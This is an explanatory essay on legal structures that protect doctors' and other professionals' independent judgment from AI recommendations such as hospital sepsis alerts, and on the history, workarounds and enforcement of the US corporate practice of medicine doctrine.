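# Legal structures that keep professional judgment independent of AI recommendations

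## What does it mean for a professional's judgment to be independent?

Professional independence is the principle that a doctor, lawyer, auditor or other licensed professional decides a case in the interest of the person they serve, not on the instructions of whoever owns the practice or pays the bill. Many legal systems protect it. Under the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, for example, some US states bar companies not owned by licensed doctors from practising medicine or controlling clinical decisions, and lawyers and auditors have their own independence rules. The people who wrote these rules mostly had human pressure in mind, such as an owner who wants more operations or an insurer who wants fewer. Professionals now also take advice from software, including AI systems, and their employers usually choose the software and decide what staff must do with its output. Whether the existing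 rules can keep a professional free to disagree with such a system depends partly on what "independent" means.

### What a licence gives and demands

A licence allows its holder to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on AI in health care. A doctor there may use an AI system as a tool, but the system may not diagnose or treat a patient.

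A professional owes the same duty to a patient or client even when somebody else pays their salary. Under the international code of ethics issued by the accountancy profession's ethics board (IESBA, 2025), an employed accountant has the same ethical responsibilities as a partner or an owner.

The professional must also meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that a reasonably careful professional would use in the same situation. Courts use this standard to judge negligence. It depends on what careful colleagues do at the time, so it can change. If most careful doctors come to consult a certain tool, a doctor who never consults it may eventually have to explain why.

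The professional also answers personally for the result. In *AI Is Creeping Into Every Aspect of Our Lives*, Samuels describes a 2024 report by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors. The Federation held the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". This accountability only makes sense if the person could have decided otherwise. A doctor who must follow the software has no control over the mistakes they are blamed for.

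### Orders and recommendations

Independent professional judgment is a decision that a licensed person makes on a case for the patient or client, without anyone else dictating it. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, a version of a rule that nearly every US state has adopted, a lawyer "shall exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". For doctors, the World Medical Association (2008), in its Declaration of Seoul, defined clinical independence as freedom to exercise professional judgment "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". The declaration limits that freedom by professional rules, standards and the evidence base, so it does not protect a doctor who simply prefers an outdated treatment.

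A professional's judgment can be independent in two ways, and it can easily have one kind of independence without the other. It is independent of other people's orders when nobody with power over the professional can command the outcome. It is independent of a recommendation when the professional forms their own view of the case and could reject the advice if the case called for it. A self-employed doctor who accepts whatever the software suggests takes no orders from anyone but has no independent view of the patient. A nurse who can see that an alert is wrong, but who must follow it or face discipline, has an independent view but isn't free to act on it.

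The IESBA code for accountants defines objectivity as judgment free of "undue influence of, or undue reliance on, individuals, organizations, technology or other factors". Influence comes from others, such as a boss or client, while reliance is the professional's own doing, and the code explicitly lists technology as something a professional can rely on too much. The Declaration of Seoul applies less clearly to AI because software is not obviously an "outside party", although the company that sells it and the hospital that imposes it are.

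Professionals can rely on others and still be independent, as doctors do with laboratory results and colleagues, if they can weigh the advice they receive. US device regulation depends partly on whether they can. In guidance from January 2026, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, set out when software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device. Among other conditions, its maker must not intend it to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgment, and must intend the clinician to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Because these conditions concern the maker's intent, a hospital can buy software that only makes suggestions and then adopt a policy requiring clinicians to follow them.

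### A hospital buys a sepsis alert

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026), the state's governor signed a bill on 30 September 2026, AB 1979, that requires health care providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent professional judgment when such a system informs their care.

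Sepsis alerts are a common example. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a hospital buys an alert, sets its threshold, and tracks how often its nurses and doctors follow it. This case is imaginary, but each of these practices exists in real hospitals.

The product could be the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Between 13% and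 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis.

Somebody has to choose the alert threshold, and the choice is only partly medical. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, which take up staff time. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends tying the threshold to resources such as intensive care beds and manpower. This is sensible, but it means that an alert partly reflects a management decision about staffing, while to the nurse it looks like a purely medical fact about the patient.

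Some arithmetic helps here. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of about 32,000 hospitalizations, 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold the model caught 62% of those cases and correctly left alone 87.6% of the stays without sepsis. Per 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Alert fires | No alert |
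|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 13 |
| No sepsis | 120 | 847 |

About six alerts in seven are false. A doctor who dismissed all of them would be right most of the time but would ignore 20 warnings about patients who had sepsis, while one who treated every flagged patient for sepsis would treat 120 people who did not have it.

How much the alert pressures clinicians depends on how the hospital sets it up. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of such designs, describes pop-ups that block the screen until the user acknowledges them, and alerts that link to a ready-made set of sepsis orders. UC San Diego uses a gentler design. According to *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, the emergency nurse there receives the alert and judges whether the doctor needs to hear about it immediately.

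AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* describes Yale monitoring how well staff comply with the workflow attached to its alert score, though this is a vendor's account and may be flattering. Hospitals have ordinary reasons to track compliance. An alert helps nobody if staff ignore it, and US hospitals also have to report on SEP-1, a federal quality measure for sepsis care. An adherence target is any measure or quota an employer sets for how often staff follow a system's output.

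Whether that target leaves room for independent judgment depends on what "follow" means. If it means going to look at the patient, clinicians can still use their own judgment, though the visit takes time. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital said that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, and that hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one. If "follow" means starting the treatment, every justified refusal counts as a failure under the target.

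An override is a decision by the professional that goes against the system's output. The most often discussed example is a clinician dismissing an alert, but treating a patient whom the system scored as low-risk is also an override. The 13 missed cases in the table will be caught only if a clinician does this, and a target that counts only responses to alerts would not include it.

### Three ways to displace a judgment

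**Enforcement** means that the employer makes staff follow the AI's output. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described a case to Scientific American. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but said it views AI as a tool that supports its care teams' judgment and does not supersede it.

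At UC Davis Medical Center, the pressure to follow the AI came from a written rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse who was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to account for a patient's leukemia. Nurses had to follow the protocol for any flagged patient and needed a doctor's approval to override it.

**Deference** occurs when a professional accepts the output though nobody insists on it, simply because it is there, or because the shift is busy and the machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. In the sepsis case, a doctor might click through to the linked orders without examining the patient, or stop worrying about a feverish patient because no alert has fired. Time pressure presumably makes deference worse. Lawyers writing in the National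 Law Review note that the FDA will now consider both time pressure and the degree of automation when it decides whether a clinician can really review a recommendation.

**Loss of skill.** Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. Accountants have worried about this for some time. IESBA's *Potential Ethics Impacts on the Behavior of PAs, Objectivity* reports that people the board consulted feared two effects of automatically generated reports. Juniors who never learn to build a report will be less able to spot errors in one, and even experienced staff will stop noticing errors once the reports become routine. These concerns are impressions from the consultation, which did not measure either effect. Hospitals could face the same problem. A nurse who has only ever looked for sepsis after an alert may have the formal right to override the alert but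 lack the skill to judge whether it is wrong.

In practice the three overlap. In Hart's story, the charge nurse seems to have deferred to the alert, and Hart received an order.

The older rules were written for cases where others try to impose decisions on professionals. According to Samuels, the main policy behind the corporate practice of medicine doctrine is to ensure that only licensed physicians make medical decisions, without interference. Under the World Medical Association's statement on patient advocacy, when an employer's or insurer's instructions conflict with the patient's interests, the doctor must try to change the decision and owes the "ultimate obligation" to the patient. A target for adherence to AI recommendations fits this pattern quite well. The World Medical Association's (2009) statement on conflicts of interest, revised in October 2025, even lists "mandatory institutional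 requirements" among the things that might distort a doctor's judgment.

Deference is much harder to prevent with such rules, because a ban on dictating decisions has no effect when nobody dictated them. Loss of skill is easier to address than deference but harder than dictation. Professional codes include a duty to stay competent, and IESBA also makes accountants responsible for the training of those who work under them. But these duties fall on individuals, who often have little control over how much they can practice without AI at work.

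### Is the freedom to disagree worth protecting?

Discretion has value only if it serves the patient or client. A hospital manager could fairly argue that hospitals buy sepsis alerts to change what staff do, and that clinicians who are free to ignore an alert will sometimes miss sepsis.

Some evidence supports the manager. Wong and colleagues found that when Epic's model correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or one of the usual sepsis tests. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports on 2022 studies of another alert, TREWS. Staff evaluated almost 90% of its warnings, against 6–45% for most systems, and mortality was 18.7% lower among flagged sepsis patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That comparison is weaker than it sounds,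 because patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, Farouk (2026) had some basis for arguing on behalf of California's hospitals, in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, that these systems save lives with "clinicians at the forefront".

Human judgment is also often inconsistent. Two doctors can read the same chart differently, and one doctor can read it differently at the end of a night shift. IESBA warns accountants about eight biases, and only automation bias requires a machine. The others include overconfidence and anchoring on the first piece of information.

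But when a consistent system is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everyone. IESBA notes that in auditing, one employee's mistake may affect a single client, while a badly automated process can affect many before anyone catches the defect. Clinicians also sometimes have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models "will never have access to all of the data that the provider has", such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Hart's objection, for example, was based on a catheter that anyone at the bedside could see.

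This supports a narrower freedom than professionals sometimes claim. It is a reason to protect the nurse who can cite the catheter as a reason for her decision, but it gives much less support to a colleague who just dislikes alerts. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Seoul likewise allows peer review to place reasonable restrictions on doctors' freedom.

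## Where did the rules against commercial control of doctors come from?

Companies in the United States employed doctors long before courts ruled on whether they could. In the mid-nineteenth century, railroads, mines and lumber companies began hiring salaried doctors because their workers often lived where there was no other doctor. Laufer (1939), in *Ethical and Legal Restrictions on Contract and Corporate Practice of Medicine*, traced how the arrangement spread. Early in the twentieth century, states passed workmen's compensation laws, which made employers responsible for injuries at work, and some states built company doctors into the new system. In the cities, mutual benefit societies used their members' fees to pay for medical care. Doctors called all of this contract practice, because the doctor's agreement was with a third party rather than the patient. According to Monnich (2001),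 in *Bringing Order to Cybermedicine*, for-profit companies also employed doctors and marketed the doctors' services to the public.

Doctors objected partly on their patients' behalf. A company doctor might have too many patients, and a lay manager might decide which patients the doctor saw and how much treatment they got. Doctors also objected on their own behalf, because companies paid badly, doctors underbid each other for contracts, and independent practitioners thought the competition unfair.

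### The medical association's rules

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, dates from the 1840s. At the time, trained doctors competed with faith healers and quacks, and the doctors' own treatments were often useless or dangerous. The AMA pressed for licensing laws, and state legislatures passed them. But its ethics code did not specifically address contract practice until 1912.

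The 1912 rule made it unprofessional for doctors to sell their services under "conditions that make it impossible to render adequate service" or that "interfere with reasonable competition among the physicians of a community". The text that Laufer reprints does not mention corporations, although Monnich describes the rule as one against corporate control.

In 1934 the AMA went further and declared it unprofessional for a doctor to work for any lay body on terms that let that body profit directly from the doctor's fees or salary. It said such work was beneath the profession's dignity, unfair competition with other doctors, harmful to the public and against public policy. In other amendments that year, the AMA conceded that contract practice was not unethical in itself, but listed seven features that would make a contract unethical, including employment conditions that made adequate care impossible,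 soliciting patients, underbidding for the contract, and preventing patients from choosing their doctor. As Laufer read the rules, a non-profit organization could still employ doctors, even if it built up a surplus as a reserve.

The AMA could enforce its rules. Committees of the county and state medical societies heard cases, and a doctor they expelled might be unable to treat patients in good hospitals. Even so, contract practice kept growing. In 1939 the AMA's own expert counted at least 2,000 medical care services and about 300 private group clinics, and doctors themselves were running more than 150 medical care plans.

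The rules also came from legislation. *Private Equity and the Corporatization of Health Care* (Fuse Brown and Hall, 2024) describes how the AMA successfully lobbied to get much of its framework into state medical practice acts. These acts mostly set out who could hold a licence and banned practice without one. Courts then had to decide how the acts applied to companies.

### Painless Parker and the low-cost clinic

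In 1915 Edgar R. Parker, a California dentist who legally changed his first name to Painless, set up a corporation called Painless Parker Dentist. A second company, whose directors included his wife but no dentists, leased offices to the first, collected all patients' fees, paid the dentists' salaries and kept the rest. Parker drew $20,000 a year. In 1929 the state's dental board suspended his licence for five years, mainly for helping the corporation, which it treated as an unlicensed "person", to practise dentistry. The California Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *Painless Parker v. Board of Dental Exam* (1932), although the judges thought it rather severe.

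The Illinois case *People v. United Medical Service* followed in 1936. United Medical Service was a for-profit company that ran a low-cost clinic in Chicago. Although licensed doctors did all the medical work, the state's attorney general sued, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that the company was practising medicine unlawfully.

Other courts soon agreed. In 1938 the California Supreme Court called it "an established doctrine" that a corporation may not practise law, medicine or dentistry. That year Pennsylvania's highest court decided a case about optometrists who worked for the Gimbel Brothers department store. Boss's *Medical, Inc* treats that decision as the foundation of Pennsylvania's doctrine. The court extended the doctrine to doctors ten years later.

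### How the courts reasoned

The first argument is about licences. There is a clear summary in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997), a later case, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may practise medicine without a licence.
2. A licence requires education, training and good character, which only a human being can have.
3. A company therefore cannot get a licence, and so cannot lawfully practise medicine.
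4. In law, what employees do at work counts as their employer's act, so a company that employs a doctor to treat patients is itself practising medicine.

The judges in Parker's case took the requirement of good character seriously. They pointed out that dental patients are often alone with the dentist and may be under anesthetic, and that no other profession outside medicine has people so completely in its power.

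The fourth step is the doubtful one. Monnich reports a critic's argument that the same logic would bar a company from running trucks, because it cannot hold a driver's licence. Nebraska's highest court had rejected the step in 1905, holding that a company could arrange treatment and collect the fees as long as qualified people provided it, since "making contracts is not practicing medicine". Courts that wanted to keep companies out therefore also gave policy reasons.

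One reason for the rules was accountability. Parker argued that running the business side of a dental practice takes only business training, so the state had no grounds to stop a layman from doing it. The California Supreme Court refused to separate the business side from the clinical side, because either "may extend into the domain of the other". It also found that the board could not discipline an unlicensed owner who broke professional standards, and that the dentist could plead that he was only an employee. Business and clinical decisions are just as hard to separate with a sepsis alert, since a manager who sets the threshold to suit staffing also changes which patients a nurse goes to see.

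The judges also worried that dentists employed by a company would owe their first duty to it and only "a secondary and divided loyalty" to the patient. A dentist who owned the practice would not have an employer to please. The judges borrowed this argument from an earlier case about a company that supplied lawyers to its members.

Finally, the judges thought that a commercial company would hire whichever dentists made it the most money, and would care less about their skill than a licensed owner would. They wrote that dentistry "is not open to commercial exploitation", and feared that it would be exploited in this way if Parker's methods became common.

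These fears are reasonable, but Parker's case was an odd fit for them. The court itself said that Parker dominated the companies, so it is hard to see him as a professional controlled by lay owners. None of the four charges alleged harm to a patient. Justice Langdon dissented and adopted the opinion of a lower court that had ruled for Parker. The lower court noted that the state's attorney general had advised the dental board in 1918 that a corporation could run the business side of a practice. It also pointed out that, on the board's reading of the statute, a dentist's widow would break the law by keeping the office open, even if she hired only licensed dentists.

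### What the doctrine consists of

The corporate practice of medicine doctrine is made up of several rules, and states combine them differently.

The ban on unlicensed practice exists in every state and comes directly from statute. The ban on lay ownership or employment is more contested, because in many states judges inferred it from the licensing law. The Source on Healthcare's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2025) counts 33 states that interpret their law as prohibiting lay corporations from employing doctors. According to ICS's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2019), a guide for Illinois chiropractors, a person without the required licence may not own any part of a physician practice in Illinois.

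Fee-splitting laws stop doctors from sharing their professional fees with lay companies, which might otherwise take a cut of each treatment without owning anything. Parker faced roughly this charge, for letting an unlicensed woman named Ramona McShane share in the profits. According to the dissent, she had bought 151 one-dollar certificates in a fund that lent money to the supply company. It compared this to prosecuting a bank's shareholders because the bank had lent money to an unlicensed dentist's landlord. The majority combined this charge with the others. In a more recent Illinois case, *Vine Street Clinic v. HealthLink*, a company that owned a network of health care providers charged them a percentage fee. The state's supreme court found such fees illegal, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. The usual worry about percentage fees is that the company earns more when the doctor bills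 more, which a flat fee avoids.

Most states allow an alternative, the professional corporation, which doctors can form to practise medicine with limited personal liability. The rules on who may own and lead one vary. Professional corporations fit poorly with the argument about licences, since a company owned by doctors has no more conscience or medical training than one owned by a department store. They fit the arguments about loyalty and discipline better, because the owners can lose their licences. They also give lay investors a way into medical practice through the "friendly physician" arrangement, in which the owner on paper is a doctor whom the management company chose and can replace.

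### Hospitals, non-profits and health maintenance organizations

A complete ban on companies employing doctors would also stop hospitals from employing them, so most states have exempted hospitals in some way. *Berlin* shows how one court did it.

Richard Berlin, a doctor, signed a five-year contract with a non-profit hospital in Illinois in December 1992. It barred him from working for a competitor within 50 miles for two years after he left. In February 1994 he resigned and immediately started work at a clinic about a mile away. When the hospital tried to enforce the restriction, Berlin argued that the whole contract was void because a hospital is a corporation and corporations may not employ doctors, and two lower courts agreed.

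The Illinois Supreme Court exempted licensed hospitals from the ban on corporations employing doctors. It found that other states had exempted hospitals for three reasons. Some had never accepted that employing a doctor amounts to practising medicine. Some exempted non-profit hospitals and health associations because concerns about profit did not apply to charities. Others reasoned that a state which licenses hospitals to treat patients must intend them to have doctors. The court found the second and third reasons persuasive but based its decision on the licence, and it treated for-profit and non-profit hospitals the same.

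It also explained why the old fears were weaker in a hospital. A hospital usually has a separate professional medical staff that is responsible for the quality of care. The hospital also has its own legal duty to patients, which a company like United Medical Service did not have. Berlin had never complained that managers interfered with his medical decisions, and his contract gave them no control over those decisions.

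Two judges dissented. They noted that the legislature had left the 1936 ruling alone for 60 years and had renewed the licensing law shortly after the appeal court decided in Berlin's favour. They thought hospitals could manage without employing doctors by granting independent doctors the right to treat patients there. They added that when the legislature wanted to let health maintenance organizations employ doctors, it had said so expressly.

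The Illinois Supreme Court considered the limits of the exception in 2002, in *Carter-Shields v. Alton Health Institute*. Vera Carter-Shields, a family doctor, worked for a non-profit without a hospital licence. A Catholic health system owned half of it, and a partnership made up mostly of doctors' groups owned the rest. Her contract required her to schedule a set number of appointments each week. She complained that compulsory meetings cut into her time with patients and that she had too few staff. Her lawyer later wrote that the institute was interfering with her ability to practise to professional standards. The court held that the contract had been void from the start. It said that non-profit status is "unrelated" to whether an organization meets the state's requirements for good care, which only a licensing scheme checks.

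Health maintenance organizations, which provide or arrange their members' care for a prepaid fee, have to employ or contract with doctors. Congress encouraged these plans with a law in 1973, but according to Fuse Brown and Hall, most state medical practice acts as then interpreted barred doctors from associating with them. In 1974 a federal court in Texas upheld the state's refusal to charter a non-profit plan in San Antonio that intended to employ doctors. The judge asked, "Where do budget considerations end and patient care begin?" State legislatures gradually wrote exceptions for health maintenance organizations, and cost control became a normal part of American medicine. By 1997 the Illinois judges were citing such plans as a reason to worry less about commercialization in hospitals.

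A 2001 Illinois statute instead lets hospitals and their affiliates employ doctors on certain conditions. The hospital must guarantee the doctors' independent medical judgment, and doctors it does not employ must periodically review the quality of care. These requirements address the problem more directly than a ban on employment does, and they could in principle cover pressure unrelated to ownership, such as an order to follow an alert.

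### Did the doctrine protect patients or doctors' incomes?

Critics have long argued that doctors used the doctrine to keep out competitors. The AMA's own objections to underbidding for contracts support this argument. Underbidding hurts other doctors, but it harms patients only if the price falls so low that care suffers, and the 1934 list already covered that problem under inadequate pay. The clinic that the Illinois court barred in 1936 was offering low-cost care during the Depression.

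The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, took up the complaint in the 1970s. In 1979, it decided a case against the AMA, concluding that the association's ethics rules had kept doctors from adopting "more economically efficient business formats". The FTC based this conclusion partly on the 1912 sentence about reasonable competition. But the case concerned the AMA's code, and state laws and court rulings against corporate practice remained in place. According to The Source on Healthcare, the FTC and the AMA have disagreed about the doctrine since it began.

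Huberfeld also objects to the doctrine in *Be Not Afraid of Change*, calling it disingenuous to pretend that money doesn't influence licensed doctors. As evidence that it does, she points to the laws that stop them from referring patients to businesses in which they have a stake. She also argues that the doctrine does nothing to make care better or safer. LSU Law's *The Changing Nature Of Physicians’ Practices* argues that the doctrine preserved private practice after the Second World War, when new technology and specialization had made it outdated for everyone except doctors.

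How these cases reached the courts gives the doctrine's defenders little support. Berlin, Carter-Shields, and a dentist in a 1935 Illinois case all invoked the doctrine to escape clauses that barred them from competing with a former employer. The dentist had opened an office across the street. Carter-Shields also had complaints about how her employer ran her practice, though some were about leave and a retirement plan.

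Defenders of the doctrine can accept some of this history. Hampton, in *Resurrection of the Prohibition on the Corporate Practice of Medicine*, agrees that the organized profession helped create the doctrine and wanted to improve its own reputation by doing so. He also says the doctrine was meant to protect the relationship between doctor and patient, and to help doctors act as fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. A rule can be good even if it benefits the people who pushed for it. Licensing, for example, raises doctors' incomes by limiting their number, but few people would abolish it for that reason.

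Mark Hall, a law professor, criticized the rules against commercial control of doctors in a 1988 article, writing that courts which thought they were protecting the public were really enforcing "the profession's economic protection policies". But in 2024 he and Fuse Brown described the same rules as useful against private equity firms, which buy medical practices and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. They admit that research on the effects of such ownership is only beginning, but argue that if legislators wait for firm answers, the investors will already have bought and sold the practices.

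So there is little direct evidence that the ban on lay ownership improves care, and good reason to think that doctors gained from it. Huberfeld's point about money is a strong argument against the idea that doctor ownership protects care from the profit motive. It is weaker against a rule that stops managers from overruling doctors about particular patients, because a doctor with mixed motives has still examined the patient and still answers to the licensing board. The Source on Healthcare describes one option that would separate the two issues, in which states would let corporations employ doctors provided that the law protected the doctors' clinical decisions.

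## How do companies get round these rules, and who enforces them?

State bans on lay ownership have not kept companies out of medicine. Nearly 80% of American doctors now work for or have ties to hospitals, health systems or other companies, according to Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues (2025). Insurers, private equity firms and other companies that are not hospitals own 30.1% of physician practices, slightly more than hospitals do. In states with a ban, a doctor owns the practice and the investor usually owns a management services organization. This is a lay company that runs the business side of the practice under contract. Rooke-Ley and colleagues write that every state permits such workarounds.

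### The friendly physician arrangement, clause by clause

The friendly physician arrangement, with its hand-picked and replaceable owner, is a bundle of contracts, most of which look ordinary when read alone.

Southern California Reproductive Center, a fertility practice, had contracts of this kind. Its doctors sold a 51% stake in 2019 to Women's Care Enterprises, a management company backed by private equity, according to *California attorney general defends state ban on corporate practice of medicine* (Becker's Physician Leadership). Mark Surrey, one of the center's doctors, owned all the shares in the professional corporation that treated the patients.

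The first way round these rules is through the professional corporation. In California, doctors must hold at least 51% of its shares, and only other licensed professionals may hold the rest. But a single doctor can own all the shares and be the only director, as the California Medical Association (2026) explains in a brief to the appeal court in Surrey's case. A management company therefore needs the cooperation of just one person. Some hospitals make their chief medical officer the owner, and if they replace the officer, ownership passes to the successor. Fuse Brown writes in *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine* that a company may list one doctor as the owner of dozens or even hundreds of practices in several states, and that these owners often have no role in patient care.

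Under the management contract, the company takes over work such as billing, payroll, computer systems and negotiations with insurers. California courts accept this if the doctor keeps control of medical decisions. In 2015 an appeal court upheld a contract under which the company leased the offices, provided equipment and handled billing and marketing. In a 2023 case about a radiology business, an appeal court treated a company as exercising unlawful control if it chose the doctors, set their caseload and pay, selected the equipment and made billing decisions. Many decisions, such as which scanner to buy, involve both business and medicine. The law firm DLA Piper's survey *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) notes that some management contracts run for a long time and give the practice very few rights to end them.

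The fee determines who gets the profit. JD Supra's *Corporate Practice of Medicine, Antikickback and Stark Analysis* describes four common types. Suppose a practice collects $5 million a year and spends $4.2 million, including doctors' pay, before it pays the management company. The company spends $400,000 on its services. With invented but plausible rates, the fees would work out as follows:

| Type of fee | Company receives | Owner keeps | Company's share of an extra $100,000 in revenue |
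|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 10% of revenue | $500,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Company's costs plus 25% | $500,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Profit sweep (all that is left) | $800,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

The last column assumes the extra revenue adds no costs. Under a profit sweep, the doctor still owns the practice but earns nothing from owning it, and the company has the strongest reason to want more treatment or higher bills.

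Many management companies also lend the practice money to pay its expenses, including the doctors' salaries. This helps a new practice, which has to pay staff before insurers pay it. But a loan can tie the practice to the lender. California's attorney general objected to the loan terms at Carbon Health, a clinic company. According to DLA Piper, Carbon Health's affiliated practices could borrow only from the management company, at above-market interest rates, and the management company had first claim on their assets.

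Share-transfer restrictions stop the owner from selling shares without the company's approval, and often from splitting or diluting them. The company has invested in the practice and does not want a stranger to take it over. The restrictions also prevent an unhappy owner from selling the practice to a colleague who would run it differently. In 2011 the state's medical board listed such restrictions among the possible signs that a company was illegally practising medicine.

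The most important clause lets the company replace the owner. Lawyers usually call it a continuity or succession agreement. The textbook use is for an owner who dies or loses their licence, according to Saran, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *California Court Decision Further Scrutinizes the Friendly PC Model*. Another doctor must then take over the practice. Companies also want the clause because it often helps them include the practice's results in their own accounts.

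Surrey's agreement went much further. He also had a contract to advise WCE, which WCE could end at any time for any reason. If it did, he had to give his shares to a doctor WCE named. WCE asked the practice to dismiss some of its doctors, according to Surrey's side, and the practice refused. WCE then ended Surrey's consulting contract and installed another owner. The trial court found that WCE had used its control of this new owner to fire a doctor Surrey would not dismiss.

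In 2024 the court appointed a receiver to transfer the practice back to Surrey. But it left the business assets with WCE, so Surrey still needed a deal with the company to run the practice. No one without a medical licence had ever owned the professional corporation.

### Who can bring a case?

State medical boards are the obvious enforcers, but their main power is over licences, which the doctor who owns the practice has and the management company does not. The California Attorney General (2026) argues that the owner of a captive practice aids and abets the company's unlicensed practice of medicine. The North Carolina Medical Board similarly complains in *On the podcast* (2026) that it too often investigates licensees who help to run practices owned by people who are not doctors. So a board that tries to punish this kind of arrangement will often punish the doctor, who may have had little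 say in how the company designed it.

The Federation of State Medical Boards tried to correct this in a report it adopted in May 2026. According to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, the federation wants enforcement aimed at those who set up and enforce the arrangements, and warns against putting "sole or disproportionate responsibility on employed physicians". Under its proposed test for real ownership, the owner should have a licence in the state, take a substantive part in clinical decisions or in running the practice, and have the final say on matters such as hiring, clinical policies and distributing the money. The report is only guidance, and boards would still need attorneys general or new laws to reach most companies.

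Few cases arise, even in North Carolina, which DLA Piper treats as one of the more active states. The state's board estimates that it handles 30 to 40 a year in which corporate practice is the main issue. Its investigators look for clauses that give the manager control of bank accounts or medical records, and they compare the practice's revenue with what the owner keeps. That comparison would make a profit sweep easy to spot, but somebody first has to bring the practice to the board's attention.

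The rules are hard to enforce because companies' arrangements with medical practices are private contracts. Rooke-Ley and colleagues point out that federal and state governments collect little information about who owns or manages medical practices. Many deals are too small to require a report to competition authorities, and state reviews of health care mergers concentrate on hospitals. Massachusetts passed a law in January 2025 that requires management companies and private equity investors to disclose more about ownership. Doctors who know what is happening may have signed agreements not to disclose it or criticize the company. The AMA now opposes such agreements if they stop doctors from speaking up for patients or reporting unsafe conditions.

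Attorneys general can sue companies directly, but they have many other laws to enforce. Doctors and competitors sometimes sue, but they usually have a contract or money at stake and may prefer a weaker rule than the public would want. In Surrey's case, California's attorney general complained that both sides were asking the appeal court for a more permissive standard than the trial court had applied.

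### The Envision lawsuit

A lawsuit by emergency doctors came closest to testing the model. Envision Healthcare, which the private equity firm KKR then owned, supplied doctors to hospital emergency departments. The physician group of the American Academy of Emergency Medicine sued Envision in December 2021, after Envision took over the group's contract at Placentia Linda Hospital in California. The group alleged that Envision controlled staffing, schedules, budgets and billing through practices that doctors owned only in name, and that it restricted where its doctors could work. The suit was unusual because a private party asked a court to declare the arrangement illegal, and such a ruling would have affected many other companies.

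The judge refused to dismiss the case because the allegations, if proven, could amount to a violation. Envision then filed for bankruptcy, which put the lawsuit on hold in 2023. The two sides settled in 2024, and Envision withdrew from California. AAEM celebrated the result in *Envision Exiting the State of California*, but conceded that the company's departure had arguably made the case moot.

The doctors got Envision out of California, but the court never ruled on the arrangement. Watkins, Saran and Ivey (2024) wrote in *Friendly PC Model Survives in California After Envision Healthcare Litigation Settlement* that no statewide ban would come directly from the case. Envision denied the allegations. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Envision exits California* called its structure "common across the healthcare sector" and said that industry-wide legal challenges to it had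 proved meritless. A company that fears losing can settle before judgment, so even a strong claim may leave other doctors without a precedent.

A group of hospital doctors in Texas won a judgment against Quantum Plus, a management company in the TeamHealth group, and its affiliated practice in a lawsuit over their staffing contract. According to Fuse Brown, the jury found that the companies had broken the state's ban by pressing doctors to put the companies' finances above patient care, and it awarded $10 million. An appeal court reversed part of the damages but upheld the finding.

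### New laws and settlements

In California, a bill to tighten the rules stalled in 2021, and the governor vetoed another in 2024. He signed SB 351 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgment of doctors and dentists, and from controlling matters including patient volume, equipment, billing codes and the hiring of doctors based on clinical skill. Contract terms that break these rules are void. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and can recover the cost of doing so.

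SB 351 applies only to private equity groups and hedge funds. When the bill was before the legislature, Fuse Brown pointed out that it would not cover Amazon or Optum, the arm of the insurer UnitedHealth that owns or controls the practices of about 10% of American doctors. The older doctrine still applies to those companies, but without the new law's enforcement powers. Fuse Brown also noted that the bill did not specifically ban friendly physician arrangements.

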